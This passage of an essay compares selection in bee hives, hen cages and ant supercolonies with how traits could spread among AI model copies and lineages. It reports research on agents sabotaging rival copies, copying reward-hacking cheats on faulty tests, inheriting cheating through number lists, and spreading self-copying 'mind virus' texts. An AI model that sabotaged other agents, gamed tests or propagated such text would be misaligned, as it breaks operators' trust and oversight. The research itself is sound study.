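Breeders can test heredity more directly than field biologists because they decide which colonies have daughters. In *The effects of colony-level selection on the social organization of honey bee* (1995), Page and Fondrk bred hives for the amount of pollen they stored. They measured 127 commercial hives and picked ten with a lot of pollen, averaging 2,051 square centimetres of comb, and ten with little, averaging 647. From these they bred a high strain and a low strain, each with five family lines, and inseminated each new queen with semen from a single male. Every generation they compared about 50 daughter hives, then bred from the hive with the most pollen in each high-strain line and the hive with the least in each low-strain line.

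High-strain hives stored 2.3 times as much pollen as low-strain hives in the first generation and six times as much by the third. Page (2021) reports in *Societies to genes* that the experiment ran for 42 generations and that the ratio had reached 21 by the thirtieth.

Page and Fondrk also traced the difference in stored pollen to the foragers. They had started the third-generation hives by putting high-strain and low-strain queens among ordinary workers, and while those workers did all the collecting, the two kinds of hive stored similar amounts. The difference appeared once the queens' own daughters had grown up. High-strain hives then had 37 percent more pollen foragers than low-strain hives and 16 percent fewer foragers of other kinds, but the same total number of foragers. Page and Fondrk had changed the foragers' behaviour purely by choosing which hives supplied the queens and males.

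Selecting individual foragers would have worked badly, according to Page. The difference between the high and low strains explained about 41 percent of the variation in how much pollen a hive stored, but only 2 percent of the variation in how much a single bee carried home. What a bee brings back on one trip depends heavily on the weather, the season and which flowers she finds. The hive's store accumulates over thousands of trips, and the bees regulate it, so genetic differences that are nearly invisible in any one forager show up in it.

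But a trait can respond to selection without being good for the colony. By the last check of the third generation, high-strain hives were raising less brood than low-strain ones, apparently because pollen filled the comb around the brood area. When Page and Fondrk gave a later generation hives twice the size, the difference in brood disappeared. Wild nests are closer in size to the smaller hives, so natural selection might well have stopped the hoarding much earlier. The experiment shows that colonies can evolve as units when somebody selects them as units, but not that nature was selecting them for pollen.

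### Hens selected by the cage

The effect of selecting groups on selfishness is clearer in hens, because a hen can harm her companions and still lay well herself. Caged hens peck at each other's feathers, which can lead to cannibalism. Farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982. Muir housed each rooster's daughters together in one cage, then either bred from the whole family or rejected it. He selected for survival and laying, and did not have to find out which hens did the pecking.

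| Hens in group cages | Generation 2 or start | Generation 6 or end |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain in eggs came from hens staying alive. Survival roughly doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by about 30 percent. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. In the sixth, mortality was about the same as the 9.1 percent among unselected hens that lived alone, and Muir concluded that this stock might no longer need beak trimming.

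The unselected hens lived in single cages, so they can't be used to measure how much of the fall in deaths was due to changes in conditions over the years. This matters because cannibalism is very sensitive to a hen's surroundings. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reports a 20 percent difference in survival between hens of the same generation at two locations. But surroundings alone seem unlikely to explain a drop in deaths from 68 percent to under 9 percent.

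Muir's comparison was also not with hens chosen one by one, so the case against choosing them that way rests on theory and on other experiments. Ellen and colleagues divide the effect of a hen's genes into two parts. If $A_D$ is the effect on her own performance and $A_S$ is the effect on each of her cage mates, then in a cage of $n$ hens her genes have a total effect of

$$A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

If a hen's genes add 20 eggs a year to her own total, but her pecking makes each of her nine cage mates lay 5 fewer, the cage as a whole loses 25 eggs a year (20 − 45 = −25). A breeder who looks only at individual records, and not at the cage's, sees the extra 20 but misses the overall loss, and therefore breeds from her, which fills the next generation's cages with peckers.

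*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* notes that the most productive hens in a coop tend to be the ones that peck and cannibalise the others, so breeding from them can reduce the total number of eggs. Ellen and colleagues cite similar reversals in other animals. When a researcher selected individual flour beetles to increase population size, the next generation's population was smaller. Quail selected individually for body weight, in groups of unrelated birds, became slightly lighter.

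The relatedness of cage mates matters a great deal. If they are sisters, a hen that pecks them harms birds that carry many of her genes, and she lowers her family's record. Among clones, selecting the best individuals always moves the group in the intended direction. Group selection is inefficient when the members are unrelated, as it was for the mixed teams of robots. However, housing and selecting hens as whole families speeds up inbreeding.

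Commercial breeders have had more modest results than Muir. Ellen and colleagues describe a programme in which the candidates for breeding lived alone and the breeders judged them by how long their relatives survived in family cages. The breeders had to choose parents before most of the survival data had come in. In the three generations with both a high-survival and a low-survival line, average survival in the two lines differed by 26 to 29 days. Compared with unselected hens, the high-survival line lived 13 days longer in one generation, 19 days longer in another, and 12 days less in the third.

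A breeder who selects on a group's output therefore selects against harm inside the group without having to detect it. That would be useful to a company choosing between teams of AI copies, if such teams inherit their habits as families of hens do. But Muir's hens never met the hens in other cages, so his selection could not favour or oppose harm to outsiders.

Breeders did the selecting in both experiments. A cage of hens, unlike an insect colony, does not found new cages, so Muir had to reproduce the groups himself. He also made sure that no hen moved between them. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which selection between groups works best. Groups should be small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and when a group fails, none of its members should go on to breed in another. Most biologists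 think this combination is rare in nature. An ordinary ant colony is large, but it comes close to meeting the other three conditions. It is a family, it keeps strangers out, and if it dies before sending out young queens and males, it leaves no descendants.

### When neighbouring nests stop competing

Some ants have lost nearly all of these conditions. They live in supercolonies, in which many nests with many queens share workers, brood and queens, and ants from one nest can enter another without a fight. *An Alpine ant’s behavioural polymorphism* reports that supercolonies range from several square metres to many square kilometres. The best-known example is the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, which has invaded southern Europe and South Africa, among other places.

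When ants move freely between the nests of a supercolony, they remove the differences that selection among nests depends on. If one nest has unusually hard-working ants, some of them soon move to neighbouring nests, where they feed brood that is no more closely related to them than any other brood in the supercolony. The between-group term of the Price equation falls to zero, and only selection within nests remains.

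Kin selection gives the same prediction. As *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* explains, if workers help unrelated ants, selection should favour selfish females that develop into queens or produce males instead of working. Helpful behaviour could persist for a while, but kin selection would no longer maintain it. A mutation that made workers lazy would barely harm the queen who carried it, because the effects of her daughters' laziness would be spread across all the queens' broods.

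Relatedness does collapse as the theory requires. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports that relatedness between nestmates is between 0.29 and 0.86 in the ant's native range, but indistinguishable from zero in the United States, where it is invasive. Other researchers have found similar losses of relatedness in supercolonies of the Argentine ant and the fire ant. The predicted breakdown in cooperation is much harder to see. Supercolonies go on cooperating over large areas and often do better than the native ants around them.

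The evidence that supercolonies eventually fail comes from the ant family tree. In 2009 Heikki Helanterä and colleagues suggested that supercolonies might be an evolutionary dead end. According to *Societies Drifting Apart?*, supercolonial ants are scattered across the tree, and none has a supercolonial sister species. If this way of life lasted, some supercolonial species would presumably have split into two supercolonial species by now. According to the study of the tawny crazy ant, no species lives in supercolonies throughout its range.

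This pattern fits a way of life that arises often and soon dies out, but the evidence is indirect. Many of the best-studied supercolonies are recent invasions, which may be too young to have decayed or split into species. The theory also doesn't predict how fast the decay should be. Where workers have lost the ability to lay eggs, a selfish mutation has to work by turning larvae into queens instead, and such a mutation could take a long time to appear.

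Relatedness in a supercolony also depends on which ants are used for comparison. Suppose 90 percent of the ants in one supercolony have a certain gene, against 10 percent in another. Two nestmates are then of the same type 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two ants taken at random from both supercolonies together. That gives a relatedness of 0.64, which looks high enough for altruism. But if a nest competes only with other nests in its own supercolony, its ants should be compared with the ants in those nests. Two ants taken at random from the same supercolony also match 82 percent of the time, so the relatedness that matters is zero. The tawny crazy ant researchers argue that in species with several distinct supercolonies, biologists should measure relatedness against local competitors, not the whole species.

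The yellow crazy ant, *Anoplolepis gracilipes*, is an exception. Workers within its supercolonies are closely related, so *Societies Drifting Apart?* considers selfish behaviour less likely to evolve there. Its supercolonies exchange few or no genes, and now differ in their DNA and in the chemicals on the ants' bodies. They might eventually become separate species. If whole supercolonies competed and some left successors, selection could act on them as it does on ordinary colonies, but they would be very few and would reproduce very rarely.

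### Success against outsiders

Selection among colonies favours anything that helps a colony found more daughter colonies, whether by using its own ground better or by taking a neighbour's.

Red harvester ants compete for foraging ground. Each morning a small group of workers called patrollers sets the directions the foragers will take, apparently in response to encounters with ants from neighbouring colonies. A colony's survival depends on how much foraging area its neighbours leave it. Ingram and colleagues report that workers frequently attack young queens from other colonies that are looking for a place to dig. A sterile worker who does this gains no offspring of her own but may be protecting her nestmates' future food, so the attack is altruistic towards her colony even though it is hostile to the queen.

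Young harvester ant queens scatter at random after mating, and Ingram and colleagues found no tendency for daughter colonies to end up next to their mothers. A colony that drives off its neighbours is therefore seldom harming its own daughters, which removes one possible reason for restraint. Where relatives do settle close together, competition between them can cancel the benefits of cooperating, as *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant* explains.

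Cooperation can also make a colony more dangerous to others. Among clonal raider ants, normal workers mount larger raids on other ants' nests than the queen-like mutants do. The mutants harm their own colony, but they are presumably less of a threat to other nests.

Neighbouring nests in a supercolony don't fight each other, but they are still in conflict with outsiders. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* describes two supercolonies in the Western Cape of South Africa that meet at the town of Elim. Ants from the two sides differ in behaviour and in the surface chemicals that ants use to recognise one another. Nests that don't have to defend against each other can grow denser and more productive, and can monopolise food together, which may be how invasive supercolonies displace native ants.

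## What differs between AI models of one lineage, and what their successors inherit

Selection can act on groups of AI copies, as it acts on ant colonies, only if the groups differ in something that their successors inherit. When a developer copies a file of weights exactly, all the successors inherit the same weights, so selection cannot change the population, however fast it grows. Messages and shared memory can still make the copies behave differently.

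Cells cannot copy DNA perfectly, so there is always some variation. They correct most errors, yet a human child typically carries several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Computers can copy more accurately, because software can calculate a short number, called a checksum, from both the original file and the copy, and discard the copy if the two numbers don't match. An error that this check misses spreads only if somebody copies the damaged file. If a company makes every copy from one master file, the error disappears with the copy that had it, just as a mutation in a completely sterile ant worker dies with her.

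Exact copying also preserves whatever the original was like. If a model was willing to harm people, a million exact copies would be willing too, even without any evolution. Because exact copies don't vary, we have reason to doubt that they will evolve to exploit one another, but we can't infer from this that they will treat outsiders well.

### Four ways to reproduce with variation

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) compared exact copying with four other ways a language model could reproduce, and tested three of them.

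| Method | What the successor inherits | Source of variation | Weights in the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The weights | None | Not tested |
| Text genome | A text that builds and trains the next model | Errors in writing out the text | Up to 1.2 million |
| Mutated weights | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes to the weights | About 10,800 |
| Teaching | A text genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | 0.6 billion |
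| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Not tested |

The text genome is a short computer program. When Hintze prompts a model with the words "Let there be life!", the model writes out the program, and a surrounding system called the box runs it. The program then builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program. A language model picks each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes a mistake, which is a mutation.

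Hintze followed one lineage for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. Every time, 14 or 15 were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any change to a program breaks it. One saved its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box couldn't find it. To test whether a harmless mutation would be inherited, Hintze added comments to the program, which the computer ignores. One offspring turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its own offspring had the same error.

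Selection can improve a lineage only if some mutations change it slightly without ending it. Hintze therefore designed a poor replicator with 48 extra lines that worked like genes, setting the size of the next model, how fast it learned and how long it trained. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Each model in a population of 100 had the same amount of computation, and whatever it didn't use for its own training went towards producing offspring. After 16 generations, exact copies made up 92 percent of offspring. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, each of which disabled two genes by deleting a line break. One made the models slightly larger and the other made them learn faster, and both changes helped them memorise the program.

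In an earlier population, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. By generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model had taken 99 of the 100 places as parent. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Selection within the population favoured the mutant until the end. When an ant colony fails, healthy neighbouring colonies can take over, but Hintze's population had no neighbours to replace it.

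Hintze also gave some lineages extra content. One carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze selected only for success at the game, and the controller was perfect after 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. If AI systems reproduced like this, good behaviour towards people would presumably decay too unless it helped them to reproduce.

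### Mutating the weights

A model that passes on its weights directly doesn't need to train its offspring. In Hintze's version, the model writes a program that copies its weights and changes a few of them at random. The text it writes also contains a controller for the block-catching game, and models with better controllers leave more offspring.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one of the 10,761 weights changed per copy, and at the lowest, only about one copy in thirty had any change. The controllers started out handling half of the trials correctly and improved to an average of only 57 to 60 percent. Most of the text was copying machinery, so most mutations that had any effect damaged the model's ability to reproduce. At the highest rate, this damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it, and most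 of the populations died out.

Twelve populations at that rate escaped because they stopped mutating. In each of them, the characters "#0" independently appeared in the line that altered the weights and turned the rest of that line into a comment. The models then copied themselves exactly, and they took over because none of their offspring were broken. Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 further populations by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

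The block-catching lineage with the text genome did better because it varied little besides its controller. Its training program was designed to make the model's predictions uncertain for the controller's 64 letters and certain for nearly everything else, so an offspring differed from its parent in about four of those letters and usually nowhere else. Some disease-causing bacteria similarly have a few stretches of DNA that mutate much faster than the rest. A lineage can therefore keep evolving if it confines variation to parts that can change safely. In Hintze's experiment, however, the mutating mechanism eventually mutated and could no longer produce three of the twelve letters.

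### Teaching a child

A short text cannot hold everything a full-sized language model has learned, so a child built from scratch has to learn from its parent. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The child had the same design as its parent but started from random weights. It learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) in text the parent had generated.

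Alibaba trained the parent on about 36 trillion tokens. After training on 2 billion, the child wrote out its text genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven standard tests. It retained a larger share of the facts its parent was surest of than of other facts, and it matched its parent less closely on text that was less like what the parent wrote unprompted. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

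The experiment took about two days on a rented data-centre processor and cost $100 to $200. An amateur could therefore make one poor copy, but not a population of good ones. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

### What this implies for large models

A perfect copy adds no variation, even when the model is large. Teaching takes much more computation as models grow, and Hintze considers it infeasible for large ones at present. The models small enough to copy by teaching can't yet write their own text genomes. When Hintze asked a range of models to write one, five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two openly released ones. The smaller of those two had 27 billion weights, about 45 times as many as the model in the teaching experiment.

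The results for mutated weights are harder to extend to large models. Hintze's models were so small that changing one weight could break the program they wrote. People routinely round off the weights of large models to save memory, and the models still work, so small random changes might do them little harm. Selection against mutation would then be weaker than in Hintze's populations, and a lineage might keep its variation for longer. Nobody would add such changes by accident, though, because leaving them out is easier.

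### Why selection favours faithful copying

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that copies itself faithfully usually has an advantage. If two lineages start at the same size and make copies at the same rate, but one spoils a tenth of its copies in each generation, the faithful lineage will be about eight times as large after 20 generations.

A lineage that mutates can still win if it finds a big enough improvement soon enough. According to *Wanted*, a paper on the population genetics of biological noise, indirect selection increases such noise only when the benefit of extra useful variants outweighs the damage from extra harmful ones. But selection doesn't act on future benefits, so it can eliminate mutation even where mutation would have been useful later.

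Natural selection can lower mutation rates in living things only to a point. More accurate copying takes more resources, and once errors are rare, preventing the last few brings so little benefit that chance matters more than selection. These limits don't apply to AI models, because exact copying also takes the fewest resources. Selection would still act on any existing variants, but once one had replaced all the others, evolution would stop until new differences appeared.

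Hintze suggests that a model could create heritable differences by copying its weights and fine-tuning the copy on training texts that its lineage inherits and alters. Hintze calls this Lamarckian rather than Darwinian evolution, because the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The distinction matters little to the risk of selfishness, because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require any particular mechanism of inheritance.

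### Family trees of released models

People already copy and fine-tune models on a very large scale, though Hintze did not test this. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones developers had made from which. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. One IBM model had 18 direct offspring, but only two of those had offspring of their own, so reproductive success varies between models.

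The researchers measured the similarity of two models by comparing their metadata, which includes labels for licence, task and languages. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how closely the weighted counts matched. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as heredity requires. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to that parent.

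Random mutation would make a model resemble its parent more than its siblings do. If each child changed a random 20 percent of its parent's traits, it would share 80 percent with its parent but only about 64 percent with a sibling, because both siblings would have changed. Siblings on Hugging Face resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, so they must have changed in similar ways.

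Traits also changed often. The licence differed between parent and child in 15 percent of cases, and the task in 23 percent. Licences tended to become more permissive, even where this may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Models that listed many languages tended to have offspring that listed only English. The offspring already differ from their parents when developers release them, so these trends belong to the inheritance term of the Price equation and are not evidence that English-only models have more descendants.

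Metadata are also a poor guide to behaviour. Two models with the same licence may treat people very differently, and sibling models may look alike partly because the same software filled in their labels. About 30 percent of derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned families vary and that relatives resemble one another, but they compared neither weights nor behaviour, so their study does not show whether any of the inherited differences involve selfishness.

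Developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues compared merging to sexual reproduction and found it much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Frequent merging might break up successful combinations of selfish traits, as mating does in insects, but it could also carry a selfish trait from one lineage into another.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

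A model can also inherit a trait from another model by training on text the other model wrote, without receiving any of its weights. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the text has nothing to do with the trait, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

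In Cloud's experiments, this worked only if the two models were closely related. A fondness for owls passed between models with the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights in a similar direction to the one the teacher's weights moved in. The student picks up the preference along with the number habits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the teacher turns its preference into numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and only a student with the same internal structure can reverse the process.

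More recent experiments suggest that shared starting weights help but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number lists from many different teachers. They counted a transfer as clear if the student favoured the target animal more than any of the control students did. The results below are for small models with 160 million weights.

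| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in a different order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Unrelated models pass on a preference only weakly through lists of numbers. But related models no longer had a consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished lists. Developers often use such probabilities to train small models from larger ones, so a trait could spread this way even to quite distant relatives.

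Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the lists by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any information in their order. In the small models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, so much of the preference was encoded in how often the teacher used each number. In a different model family, only 5 to 36 percent remained. A person checking such data for references to animals would find nothing wrong.

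Dubiński and colleagues found that students can also acquire traits more consequential than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27 to 60 percent accuracy at counting letters. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers from the teacher, did so for 23.5 percent of women's names and never for men's. In a third experiment, they made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the same model without that training.

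In every experiment, the student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher, and some transfers worked only with particular training methods. Nief and colleagues, who call the effect fragile, found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, and that it usually weakened when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Tang and colleagues, however, did get a transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights. It remains unclear how often subliminal learning happens in ordinary development.

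Unwanted traits can persist from one commercial model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which became noticeable with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. Much of the increase came from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the scoring system tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to other responses, and many examples of it ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had started training that model before it found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again.

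These goblins spread because training rewarded models for mentioning them and reused text helped to pass the habit on, not because models that mentioned them attracted more users. OpenAI responded by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. That was possible because anyone can search for the word "goblin", but a word search can't find a tendency to cheat that passes through lists of numbers.

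### Blind mutation and deliberate redesign

Mutations in DNA occur regardless of whether they would be useful. Developers, by contrast, change a model in ways they expect to improve it, and AI systems increasingly help them. Lo and Zhao use an example to estimate how much faster such directed change could be. In it, the environment changes and a new behaviour becomes the best one, but only one individual in 10,000 already has it. They ask how long it takes for the growth the population loses by behaving wrongly to fall to 1 percent of its initial value.

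With natural selection alone, it takes about 145 generations, because the few well-adapted individuals must first multiply. Now suppose that the others can learn, that their offspring inherit what they learned, and that this closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation. After $t$ generations, the gap is $0.9^t$ of its original size. The loss depends on roughly the square of the gap, so it reaches the target when

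$$0.9^{2t} \le 0.01$$

This takes 22 generations. If each generation also tries one redesigned variant, which closes up to half of the remaining gap before any learning, the average falls to about six.

The exact numbers depend on the chosen values, and the calculation assumes that learning and redesign always improve behaviour. But it shows how a population of identical copies could start to change again. Without mutation, natural selection cannot spread a better behaviour that no individual has to begin with, but learning and redesign can create one. A release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the April PNAS paper gives the same two abilities, inheriting acquired traits and improving by design, as reasons AI could evolve faster than living things.

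Redesign can also produce much larger changes than mutation, which is why Harris models AI evolution as a series of leaps. After such a leap, a successor may lack whatever made its parent successful, so a selfish trait that spread in one generation could be gone in the next.

But selfish traits could appear just as suddenly, as they seem to have done in the queen-like raider ants. A redesigned AI system might be selfish, towards fellow copies or towards people, without any slightly selfish ancestors to serve as a warning. Selection would not have created this selfishness, but could still spread it if the new system's successors inherited it and people or other systems ran more of them.

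## How behaviour spreads between copies with the same weights

Two copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because a language model's output depends on the text it is given and partly on chance. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one AI agent from another, namely its context, the software around it and the underlying model. When all three match, copies act very alike. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model began building a game together, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

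Copies with identical weights can come into conflict just because they have different instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same server program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without telling it about the others. With every model Anthropic tried, the copies soon sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that kept killing a rival's processes. Of 120 runs with the recent model Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Selection played no part in these fights, since nobody was choosing which copies to run again.

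### Which differences can last

Selection can use a difference between copies only if the difference outlasts the session and reaches other copies.

| Source of difference | Does it outlast the session? | Does it reach other copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, until somebody edits them | If somebody starts other copies with them |
| Conversation history | Only if software saves it | If somebody copies it, or the agent sends messages |
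| Saved memory | Yes | If copies share the memory |
| Tools, and files made with them | The files do | If copies use the same workspace |
| Chance in choosing words | No | Only if the result ends up in a message, file or memory |

Chance therefore produces variation among copies, but that variation is not inherited unless a copy writes its unusual idea down. Where it writes the idea strongly affects whether the idea spreads. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that urge an AI agent to save them and pass them on. Each agent exchanged messages with another agent, then lost its conversation and kept only its files. If it had saved the text in a file that the software loads into its instructions at every start, 55 percent of its attempts to infect the next agent succeeded. If it had used an ordinary file, only 17 percent succeeded, mostly because the agent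 never mentioned the text after it restarted.

When many copies share a memory, something has to determine what goes into it. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this selection as a form of breeding. Agents write candidate memories, and the system's rules determine which become lasting and shared. A difference in behaviour can also spread without any agent stating it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used unrelated words to bias one agent towards a concept, and found a weaker but persistent bias throughout its six-agent network.

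### An experiment on contagious cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted again in every round. About 16,000 of these ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so in most of the experiments the agents were copies of one another.

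Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the test, for instance by recognising its input and returning the wrong answer required to pass.

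Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' latest submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These teams produced their own first cheats. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

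Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A honeybee worker polices her nestmates by eating their eggs, but the reviewer left the rejected cheats in the record, where other agents could still see how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

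Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' previous submissions without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. After three further rounds, cheating reached 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

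That last comparison probably overstates the effect of neighbours. Vaid planted only one cheat per network, so some agents and their neighbours may have cheated because they were all working on a problem that encouraged it. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy. The experiments that changed only what the record showed are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

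The habit also mostly ended with the conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished, at 39 percent against 32. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

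Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. How readily a copy picks up cheating therefore depends partly on its weights, and copies with the same weights share the same resistance or susceptibility.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether copies pick up a behaviour from each other or were already inclined towards it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading among OpenAI's agents in 2026 through a message board. It adds that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have reached mainly agents that were inclined to cheat anyway.

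### What selection would need

Vaid's experiments show that cheating can pass between copies, but not that natural selection favours it. Each network had 256 agents in every round, and a cheating agent gained no extra successors. Its code also went to the same six neighbours as honest code would have. Cheating spread by changing what agents did, without affecting which agents existed.

Selection would favour cheating copies only if cheating got them run more often. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this. In that study, cheating passed from one coding agent to others, and it could lead the system to send more tasks to the agents that cheated. It could also survive the step in which the system combines several candidate solutions. Extra tasks do not by themselves give an agent more descendants,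 but they would if the operator started extra copies with the busiest agent's instructions and notes.

Alternatively, selection could act on the cheats themselves, as pieces of text. Some of Vaid's cheats spread better than others. In one experiment, 48 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that another agent had written, compared with 11 of 84 after seeing one written by the experimenters. But selection also requires heredity, and there is no evidence of that here, because agents wrote their own code when they cheated, and nobody tested whether a persuasive cheat inspires cheats that are equally persuasive.

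In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) met all three of Lewontin's conditions without changing the weights. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and each replacement received a reworded copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

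Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the first market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token cost 1 unit. At the starting average of 309 tokens per answer, an agent in the second market would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while an agent that used fewer than 100 tokens per answer would never go bankrupt.

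Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the second, where the surviving instructions told agents to answer quickly and show no working. In a third set of populations, the researchers removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. Rewording alone may therefore favour careful instructions, which makes the drop in the second market more striking. In eight of the second market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from one of the original 20 agents.

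The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not have been scheming. The losers were the outsiders who wanted correct answers. Fellow copies suffered only in that successful instructions replaced unsuccessful ones. Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection can change the behaviour of copies through text alone. But they built the copying into their market, so they don't show how often companies run their agents this way.

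Selection can act on text without any bankruptcies. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents learn from one another's results and vote on a shared norm. The system then broadcasts the winning norm to every agent, which preserves it for the next round.

### Texts that promote their own copying

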